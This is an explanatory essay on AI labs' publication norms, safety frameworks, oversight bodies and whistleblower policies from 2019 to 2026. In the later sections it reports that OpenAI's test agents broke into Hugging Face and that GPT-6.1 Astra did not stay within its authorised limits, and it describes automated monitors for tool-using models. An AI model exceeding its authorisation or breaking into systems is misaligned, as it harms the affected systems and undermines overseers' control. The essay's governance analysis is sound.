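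On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released a full-size copy of GPT-2 to show that copying it was easy. Two days earlier, OpenAI had reported that nobody had released a full-size model. In September, Salesforce published a slightly larger model that let users choose the style of the text. Cameron admitted that these models contributed to OpenAI's decision to release its own full-size model in November.

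Google had helped with the copying. Its cloud computing service gave Leahy about $43,000 worth of free computing and the Brown students about $500,000 worth, although Gokaslan thought a patient team could have managed on less than $10,000. He said Google wanted to show how well its chips trained large models. The company asked the students to publish quietly because it didn't want headlines about handing out dangerous computing power. A few months later, Google researchers withheld the weights of a new chatbot, citing safety and bias among their reasons.

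Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. He estimates that four to seven months passed before a malicious user could download a model comparable to the largest GPT-2. Several companies also held back their own models. AI21, an Israeli firm, did so out of respect for OpenAI's staff, even though it thought they exaggerated the danger. Shevlane argues that companies can follow such a norm more easily than universities because managers can block a release, and lawyers and publicists worry about bad press. But OpenAI also needed the cooperation of every student who could obtain the computing power to train a similar model, and one refusal was enough to make such a model public, as the unilateralist's curse would suggest.

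Breit had needed only the cooperation of journal editors to control publication on fission. OpenAI had nobody comparable to ask, because AI researchers upload their own papers and models. The papers accepted at just one large conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations.

Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that the worry about releasing GPT-2's weights was obviously misplaced in retrospect, although it led OpenAI to start releasing models step by step. He is probably right that the release would have done little harm. But Cameron and Shlegeris had defended the staged release partly as practice for later models, and it made sense to practise on a model that could do little damage.

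### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Zellers and OpenAI disagreed about who gains more when someone publishes a dangerous result. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication helps attackers only if they would not have got the knowledge anyway and are able to use it, so it matters most to people who could apply a discovery but could not have made it. Publication helps defenders if they did not already know about the problem, a solution exists and people can adopt it easily.

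These conditions favour publishing software flaws. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers may also find the flaw on their own. Many critics of OpenAI borrowed their arguments from software security. Gokaslan, for instance, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so common for software flaws. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to language models to guard against misuse.

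Shevlane and Dafoe reply that AI is often used to exploit people, whose weaknesses are harder to fix than software flaws. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. No patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice, and society would work less well if they stopped. Detection software may not be enough either, since attackers can discard the fakes it catches and use the rest. When the Grover team used their detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect.

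Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so a paper could harm security and still be worth publishing. They also reject the common excuse, used by Joliot in 1939, that somebody else will soon publish anyway. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they want the whole field to make.

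Their argument applies less well to Ruth's finding, because software makers can patch the flaws her model exploits. Publishing the checkpoint would be much more dangerous, because the model could find new flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe also distinguish the parts of a publication by whom they help. A scientific insight is most useful to experts who nearly had it themselves, code helps people with less skill, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

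### Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru

In March 2019 researchers and managers from several organisations met over dinner but did not agree on whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publication. Company review already existed, and the power to stop dangerous papers also lets reviewers stop embarrassing ones.

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on AI ethics, wrote a paper with Emily Bender and others about the risks of large language models. Google was building such models, and its reviewers asked her not to publish the paper yet. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru and her co-authors had submitted it for review a day before the deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks. He also said they had ignored relevant research on making models more efficient and less biased.

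Gebru says that managers ordered her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees, without properly discussing what was wrong with it. She replied that she would arrange to leave later unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had been consulted and what they had said. Google answered that it accepted her resignation immediately. Gebru says that Google fired her. Google says that she resigned, as does Shevlane in a brief mention of the case. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru and worked on the paper, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company.

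The paper discussed existing research and gave no instructions for building anything dangerous, so Google could not have stopped it to protect the public from an information hazard. A peer-reviewed conference published it in 2021, which counts against Dean's criticism of its quality, though a company may reasonably set a higher standard. Dean may also have been right about the deadline, but the review was confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether Google would have enforced it for a paper that praised its models. Whichever account of Gebru's departure is correct, she lost her job after objecting to the review.

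Shevlane thinks similar reviews probably explain why some companies held back risky language models after GPT-2. If so, the kind of power Google used against Gebru's paper also made that restraint possible.

### From withheld weights to withheld methods

In 2020, OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 through an online platform instead of repeating the staged release it had used for GPT-2. Developers sent requests to the model, and the weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. GPT-3 cost far more to train than GPT-2, so fewer people could reproduce it.

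Hosting a model protects it only until the weights leak. In 2022 the British company Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

OpenAI still described the design of GPT-3 in a paper, but it stopped doing this with GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report gave test results but left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

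In 2023 OpenAI let paying customers use GPT-4 but did not disclose how it had made the model, reversing its approach in 2019, when it explained how GPT-2 worked but withheld the full version. The missing details would mainly have helped organisations with enough money to train a similar model, and most of those were OpenAI's competitors. Competition therefore probably explains more of the omission than safety does, although a hostile government could also have afforded to use the details.

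### Who approves a paper

OpenAI and MIRI announced their 2018 policies themselves, and OpenAI published the terms of the GPT-2 release, including a draft contract for its research partners. None of these documents covers who must approve an ordinary paper at OpenAI or on what grounds they can refuse. The public knows about paper approval in 2025 mostly from the press and people who have worked at the labs.

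The most specific account concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to convince several members of staff before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper the company had become especially reluctant to release papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad compared with rivals. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, summarises the article and also collects accounts from the other large labs.

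Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that many people at the company worked on safety but that most of their work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company published most of its research relevant to extinction risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as hate speech and attempts to trick models with hidden instructions. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance when his research drew attention to extinction risk. Gao conceded he might be better than most at ignoring such pressure.

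An unnamed former policy researcher at OpenAI said that approval to publish had come to require more steps over the years, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. In late 2023, a prominent member of staff at Anthropic said the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. Another Anthropic researcher later said that staff were generally very free to publish, and that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

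These accounts are good evidence that labs keep some safety research internal, but much weaker evidence of why, since most employees see only the decisions about their own papers. According to the post, ordinary causes such as lack of time probably explain most unpublished safety work.

### What it costs to keep safety research internal

When a lab discovers a way to make models safer and keeps it private, other labs may release models without it or spend months rediscovering it. Researchers outside the labs have to guess what the companies are working on, so they sometimes repeat work a lab has already finished or neglect an important problem because they assume a lab is solving it.

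If labs publish problems mainly when they have solutions, readers will get too optimistic a picture. Suppose a lab finds ten ways in which its models behave dangerously and fixes six. If it publishes only those six, other researchers won't know about the remaining four, which are the ones that need more people working on them.

A lab could have several selfish reasons for keeping a safety technique private. It might want customers to regard it as the only safe company, or want a head start if governments tighten safety rules. It might also fear criticism for not using a technique that works but costs too much to use. The evidence for these motives at AI labs is limited, but the forum post cites 2025 interviews with people at self-driving car companies, some of whom described safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data.

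There are also legitimate reasons for secrecy. Explaining how to get past a released model's safeguards helps criminals do it. Some researchers also worry that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI will learn to misbehave. Safety research can also make models more capable, as MIRI feared. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique. It helped make chatbots useful enough to sell, and the revenue paid for more powerful models.

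Labs can avoid some of these problems by sharing results privately. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities of concern. The agreement's public description does not appear to cover techniques for making models safer, and it's unclear how binding the commitments are. Researchers outside the four companies would still have to wait for the labs to publish.

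## Oversight bodies inside the labs, 2023 to 2026

When a lab keeps a dangerous result secret, its own staff have to decide how to respond. Since 2023 the largest labs have written down part of that process in safety frameworks, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such frameworks by December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight included conditions for halting its development.

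A threshold does little unless someone has the power to decide that a model has crossed it and make colleagues stop. The labs have given that power to quite different people, but in most cases to the executives who want the model finished.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and explaining why it thinks the benefits justify them. Specialists inside the company draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders,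 became the Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024.

At least 200 Anthropic employees get the complete Risk Report, and everyone with ordinary clearance gets a version with few redactions. Until July, everyone with ordinary clearance got the complete report, but Anthropic decided that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It expects employees who have read the full text to object if the public version leaves out something important.

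The reports cover every publicly deployed model. They also cover a model used only inside Anthropic if it poses significantly greater risks than earlier models, either of sabotage by the model itself or from the automation of research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days from making that judgment to publish an analysis. Ruth's finding would fit this scheme awkwardly, because the policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage, and one for automated research, but none for cyberattack. Her break-in would count mainly as evidence that the model could sabotage Anthropic's own systems.

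Anthropic's board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that a dangerous model adds little risk because competitors' models are already just as dangerous.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give people with no financial stake in the company influence over its board. The Trust's role is to elect a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic gave it further powers in April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The Trust now receives regular briefings, can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and can approve or reject the choice of reviewers.

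Observers disagree about how much protection the Trust provides. Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argued that directors of a public benefit corporation, which is Anthropic's legal form, could lawfully dismiss the chief executive for the public good even at enormous cost to shareholders, but doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company began marketing its shares to public investors on 10 November 2026, which may make the Trust's position harder.

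Anthropic staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, to the officer or to an executive who doesn't work under the officer. A complaint about the officer must reach a director. The board gets a summary of all reports every quarter, including those the company could not substantiate, and hears promptly of any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk.

Anthropic has admitted to some breaches. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. It judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. The missing techniques deserve more attention than the delay, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. An outside firm now has to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not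 whether its decisions were good.

### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. But the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company use temporary measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level while it built the required ones. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, turned the strictest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic said it could not commit to following them alone.

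Its reason was that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one lab paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the lab that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models.

Whether this argument works depends on how much a pause changes what other labs do. Suppose two labs each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next year. The chance that at least one does is 1.99%. If one lab pauses and the other carries on as before, the chance falls to 1%. The pause makes things worse in that year only if it raises the other lab's risk above 1.99%, roughly double what it was. Anthropic gives reasons to expect some increase but doesn't estimate its size. It could also reply that the main harm comes in later years, when a careful lab has fallen behind.

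Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards. It will then wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to hurry.

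Both promises also depend on how Anthropic defines a highly capable model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so in the policy's example, a ninefold annual improvement would have to become 81-fold. In July Anthropic clarified that the pace would not count as doubled if AI tools only made up for a slowdown with other causes. A model could therefore speed up research a great deal without triggering either promise.

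*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on the post at LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, answered that the old text read as an unconditional promise and that making it conditional was a massive change. The commenter has the stronger argument. Anthropic could revise the old promise, but it had to do so publicly, and it drew some criticism. A decision to continue under the new policy breaks no promise, so it attracts less notice.

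Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the change in a list of complaints against Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses the list and a reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei pointed to costly decisions the company had made anyway, including delaying its Mythos model. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety without a rule requiring it. The policy also now says that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises don't cover. But the old pledge was meant to make Anthropic pause even when its executives would rather not.

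In place of the pledge, Anthropic sets itself public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an automated method of attacking its safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for weaknesses. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. The goals are useful, but Anthropic chooses them and says they are not hard commitments.

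### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI issued a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and created the Safety Advisory Group under it, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The second version, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new one. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

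OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is made up of the company's own safety leaders. It reviews test results and safeguards, and it can recommend approving a model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves the final decision to OpenAI's leadership. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions, and the board can reverse them.

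That committee became more independent over time. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, its leaders included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Forms Another Safety Committee After Dismantling Prior Team* (2024). That September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become independent, with authority to delay a release, under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the company keep the committee under its nonprofit foundation, with the power to halt releases.

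OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its standards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. Anthropic took a similar position ten months later.

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a separate document for legal compliance. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this and keeps the Preparedness Framework as well. Calvin complains that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. If he is right, only Anthropic's voluntary policy covers internal use, which is the case that worries Ruth.

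### How OpenAI changed its rules after August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. A few weeks earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools and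 access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also describes who can now stop a run. Automated monitors watch the most capable models while they use tools in training and testing. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

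This rule is stronger than any power the Safety Advisory Group has. The group has to persuade executives to stop work, whereas under the rule work stops unless someone can explain the alarm. The rule also gives the decision to people who can read the logs. But it applies to sudden events. An engineer who thinks a model has become too capable over several months will not set off an alarm and still needs the slower process. OpenAI did not disclose whether the advisory group or the board committee had asked for the August pause.

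OpenAI promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's long-term aim is a safety case, a complete, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe, like those nuclear operators prepare. OpenAI was still drafting a framework to make this a rule.

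By 18 November each model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. The separate review for internal use is an improvement for someone in Ruth's position. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds only that these decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, so staff might be allowed to use a dangerous model without either body considering the decision.

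### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Outsiders know less about who decides at the other three large American labs. Google DeepMind's framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without extra protection might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The levels cover misuse, automated machine-learning research and misaligned behaviour. In the February 2025 version, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response when a model came close to a level. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the council. The framework does not list the other members or provide for publishing their disagreements.

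In an unusually blunt promise that METR quotes, Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and "cannot be mitigated". The promise doesn't specify who judges that mitigation has failed, so if that person were an executive who always believed a fix was a month away, Meta would never have to stop.

xAI relies more than most labs on numerical test scores, which in principle leave less room for argument. But it describes these as thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", so it has not promised to use them. METR lists xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment but not among those with conditions for halting development. A model that was dangerous while still in training could therefore fall outside xAI's stopping rules altogether.

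### The bodies compared

| Body | Members | Independence from management | Information received | Power to block | Published record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Two senior staff | None | Full Risk Reports and internal criticism | Final decision in ordinary cases | Risk Reports and decisions on thresholds |
| Anthropic's board | Directors, including executives | Partial | Risk Reports after approval; quarterly summaries of reported breaches | Must approve when a decision leans on competitors' risks | Approval of changes to the policy |
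| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake | High, but shareholders can change its powers | Risk Reports after approval; regular briefings | Same as the board; also approves outside reviewers | Commentary in Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety leaders | Low | Test results and planned safeguards | None; it recommends | Findings in reports on new models, such as o3 in 2025 |
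| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors, under Zico Kolter | Formally independent since September 2024 | Briefings from management | Can delay or halt a release | Review of the o1 model before release in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | Internal group under Shane Legg | Low | Plans for responding to a dangerous capability | Approves those plans | No individual decisions in the framework |

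The records in the last column are nearly all approvals or routine reviews. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), for instance, closes with a commentary from the Trust, not an account of a plan the trustees rejected. This doesn't prove that the bodies never refuse anything, because a good reviewer often gets a plan changed before a vote, and the lab has little reason to publicise the first draft.

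### The board that dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023, a month before OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, four of the six directors on the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been consistently candid with them but gave the public no examples. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that his removal put at risk. Within five days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

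A law firm that investigated for the new board reported in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. These accounts are compatible, because directors can distrust what a chief executive tells them about safety without having a complaint about a particular product.

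The board had the legal power to act, but it depended on staff and investors to keep the company running, and it had not persuaded them. Its silence about its reasons made persuading employees harder, because they had to choose between trusting a chief executive they knew and accepting an accusation they could not check. A safety committee that halted a valuable release would also need to show employees enough of the evidence to keep their support, and that evidence might be what the lab most wants to keep secret.

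The present committee can delay a model, a narrower power that it could use with less upheaval than dismissing the chief executive would cause. However, it still gets much of its information from management, which is what Toner complained about.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, said the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. OpenAI later cited the model as an example of holding back a release when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

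This case is the best evidence so far that internal review can stop a valuable release. OpenAI's staff found the fault, and the company gave up a flagship release weeks before it was due. Outsiders had no access to the model, so they could not have discovered the problem until customers did.

But OpenAI made this decision under heavy scrutiny. It had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in the summer, and another incident would have been very damaging. In November, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, not findings, but an executive in OpenAI's position could still have shelved the model out of commercial caution alone. A lab's decision to stop a profitable release would be more informative if it came without outside scrutiny.

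OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers, but shelving a release does not delete the model, and a model that exceeds its authority can also do so on the company's own servers. The decision about whether to use a model internally matters at least as much as the decision about whether to release it, and the public has learned much less about it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

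OpenAI already had such a committee, and Anthropic had a board and a Trust with defined roles. The promise might therefore change more at xAI, which had no published condition for halting development. But a committee that meets four times a year to hear a presentation would satisfy the wording, so the effect depends on details such as who appoints the committee, whether it can see test results before management summarises them, and whether it can stop work on a model that staff are already using.

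The auditor's value depends on similar details. In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its models and staff, and presented this as part of its commitment under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi accepts that this plausibly meets the accord but argues that it falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outsiders the same access as an employee.

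Anthropic's policy on outside reviewers is a useful standard for judging the accord's auditors. A reviewer of its Risk Reports must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must have reasons to be candid, and may publish criticism that leaves out confidential details. The policy's weakness is that Anthropic must use a reviewer only if a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that outside researchers could not judge its conclusions, or if the Trust asks for one. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research organisation GovAI, treats approval by the board and the Trust as something for special cases too.

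### Whether insiders can review themselves

Internal reviewers have the advantage of knowing the context, without which a test result often makes little sense. Anthropic's internal report on its 2024 tests, for example, disclosed that some of them had lacked basic techniques, which readers could not have learned from the scores alone. Insiders can also act quickly. OpenAI's teams have 30 minutes to explain an alarm, while Anthropic gives an outside reviewer 30 days to comment on a report. A lab can also show its own staff attack logs or weapons results that it could not safely share widely.

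The objection is that these reviewers depend on the people they review. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group who recommends against a release is advising the executives who set her pay and can remove her from the group. She may also own shares that would lose value if the company fell behind. These interests can influence even an honest reviewer, because a borderline test result is easy to read optimistically. The executives have the same interests, and they make the judgment even when the evidence is least clear. In February 2026, Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached its threshold for automated research, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

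Anthropic does not want external reviewers who rely completely on work from AI companies like itself for their income and standing. Its own Responsible Scaling Officer and nearly everyone who drafts its Risk Reports would fail that test, as would their counterparts at every other lab.

Adding more internal reviewers helps less than it seems to, since colleagues who read the same report tend to make the same mistakes. Dividing the work between staff and an independent reviewer would be more useful. Staff who can see the logs should be able to stop a model immediately, as OpenAI's teams now can, and a wrongly stopped run wastes some of the company's time and money. Restarting a dangerous model is less urgent, and a company's interests conflict most with caution at that point, so a lab could wait for an independent reviewer before deciding.

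## From silencing agreements to published reporting policies, 2024 to 2026

Boards and safety committees can act only on concerns that reach them. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to promise not to disparage the company or lose their vested equity, the part of their stake they had already earned. TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’* noted that this equity could be worth far more than a salary.

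Someone bound only by a confidentiality agreement can still call her old employer reckless, as long as she relies on public facts. A non-disparagement agreement forbids that too. Tying the agreement to equity also made it easier to enforce, because OpenAI could have kept the equity a critic had earned without having to sue her and prove that she had caused harm.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, left in 2024 and refused to sign the company's silencing agreement. According to News Anyway's *Meet the AI Whistleblowers Risking Everything to Expose Big Tech’s Blind Spots* (2026), the agreement would have permanently limited what he could say about his time there, and he "apparently" gave up a sizeable stake. Because the article gives no amount and cites no document, and OpenAI dropped the practice soon afterwards, it is safer to say that he risked the money than that he lost it.

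The terms became public in May. On May 18, Sam Altman wrote on X that he was embarrassed OpenAI could have withdrawn vested equity, and that the company would change the agreement. CNBC then saw an internal memo ending the practice, according to InformationWeek's *OpenAI Employees Pen Letter Calling for Whistleblower Protections*.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the change but said that the agreements employees signed when they joined had historically also put their vested equity at risk. They could lose it if OpenAI dismissed them for "cause", which included breaching confidentiality. He added that staff might still fear dismissal or a lawsuit for damages.

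Technology companies do enforce contracts that limit criticism. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, published a book criticizing the company, it used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting the book. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes how, on a London stage in late 2025, she mimed sealing her lips and let her fellow speaker answer whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

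### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo, Hilton and eleven others published the Right to Warn letter. All the signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
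3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can discuss risks publicly if they protect trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Companies usually object that protecting people who speak out will expose trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have made this argument when lobbying against laws that contain whistleblower protections, according to The Information. Transformer's reporter, who is sympathetic to whistleblowers, agrees that executives have reason to fear staff releasing trade secrets and calling it whistleblowing.

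But a company loses no trade secret when a former employee calls it reckless or an engineer writes anonymously to the board. Trade secrecy is a much stronger objection to public disclosure of confidential information. A training method can be both dangerous and valuable, and an employee who wanted to publish it would decide for herself whether the internal routes had failed. In a company with thousands of employees, this creates a risk of the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious employee could act alone.

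The signatories answered that a company could largely prevent public disclosures by building an adequate anonymous process, since they accepted that staff should use it first. This is a reasonable bargain, but the company and the employee may disagree about whether a process is adequate, and the signatories did not say who would decide.

Juliette Powell, who has studied employee protests for years, told TechRepublic that open letters achieve little without public support, and that pressure on boards or investors might work better. OpenAI published a reporting policy four months after the letter. By then it had also faced bad press and a complaint to a regulator, so it's hard to tell how much the letter contributed.

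### The complaint to the SEC and the policy of October 2024

In July 2024, newspapers reported that whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. Insiders said the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. Such a rule would let a company learn of a complaint before the regulator did, and perhaps stop it.

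OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. Both sides could be partly right. A company may not intend a ban on disclosure to "any third party" to cover regulators, but a cautious employee could easily read it that way and is unlikely to ask the legal department.

That October OpenAI published its three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), in which it said it did not prohibit anyone from reporting to the SEC or other enforcement agencies or giving them documents. Staff could take concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that OpenAI had opened in April 2024. The policy forbade retaliation even if a concern turned out to be unfounded, and barred staff from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

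The policy was much weaker on disagreements about safety. OpenAI would investigate a breach of the law or of company rules on AI as possible misconduct. It would treat a complaint about a product launch or the direction of research as a concern about a business decision and refer it to the team responsible for that subject. If Ruth had objected to her colleagues' use of a dangerous model, her objection could therefore have gone back to the people she disagreed with. OpenAI set no deadlines and asked staff not to investigate for themselves.

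Transformer pointed out another conflict of interest. OpenAI's legal team received reports and would also defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit.

### OpenAI's policy of January 2026

OpenAI replaced this document on 12 January 2026 with the 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The new policy applies to employees, interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in an appendix for the European Union.

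What happens to a report depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI classifies it as misconduct or as an AI safety concern. Misconduct is behaviour that breaks the law or company policy, or endangers health and safety at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process and new risks from a model's capabilities.

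OpenAI's categories of misconduct and safety concerns overlap. An intentional violation of its AI policies counts as misconduct, but OpenAI lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. An employee who discovers that a team skipped a required test may not know whether it did so on purpose, so she may not know how OpenAI will handle her report.

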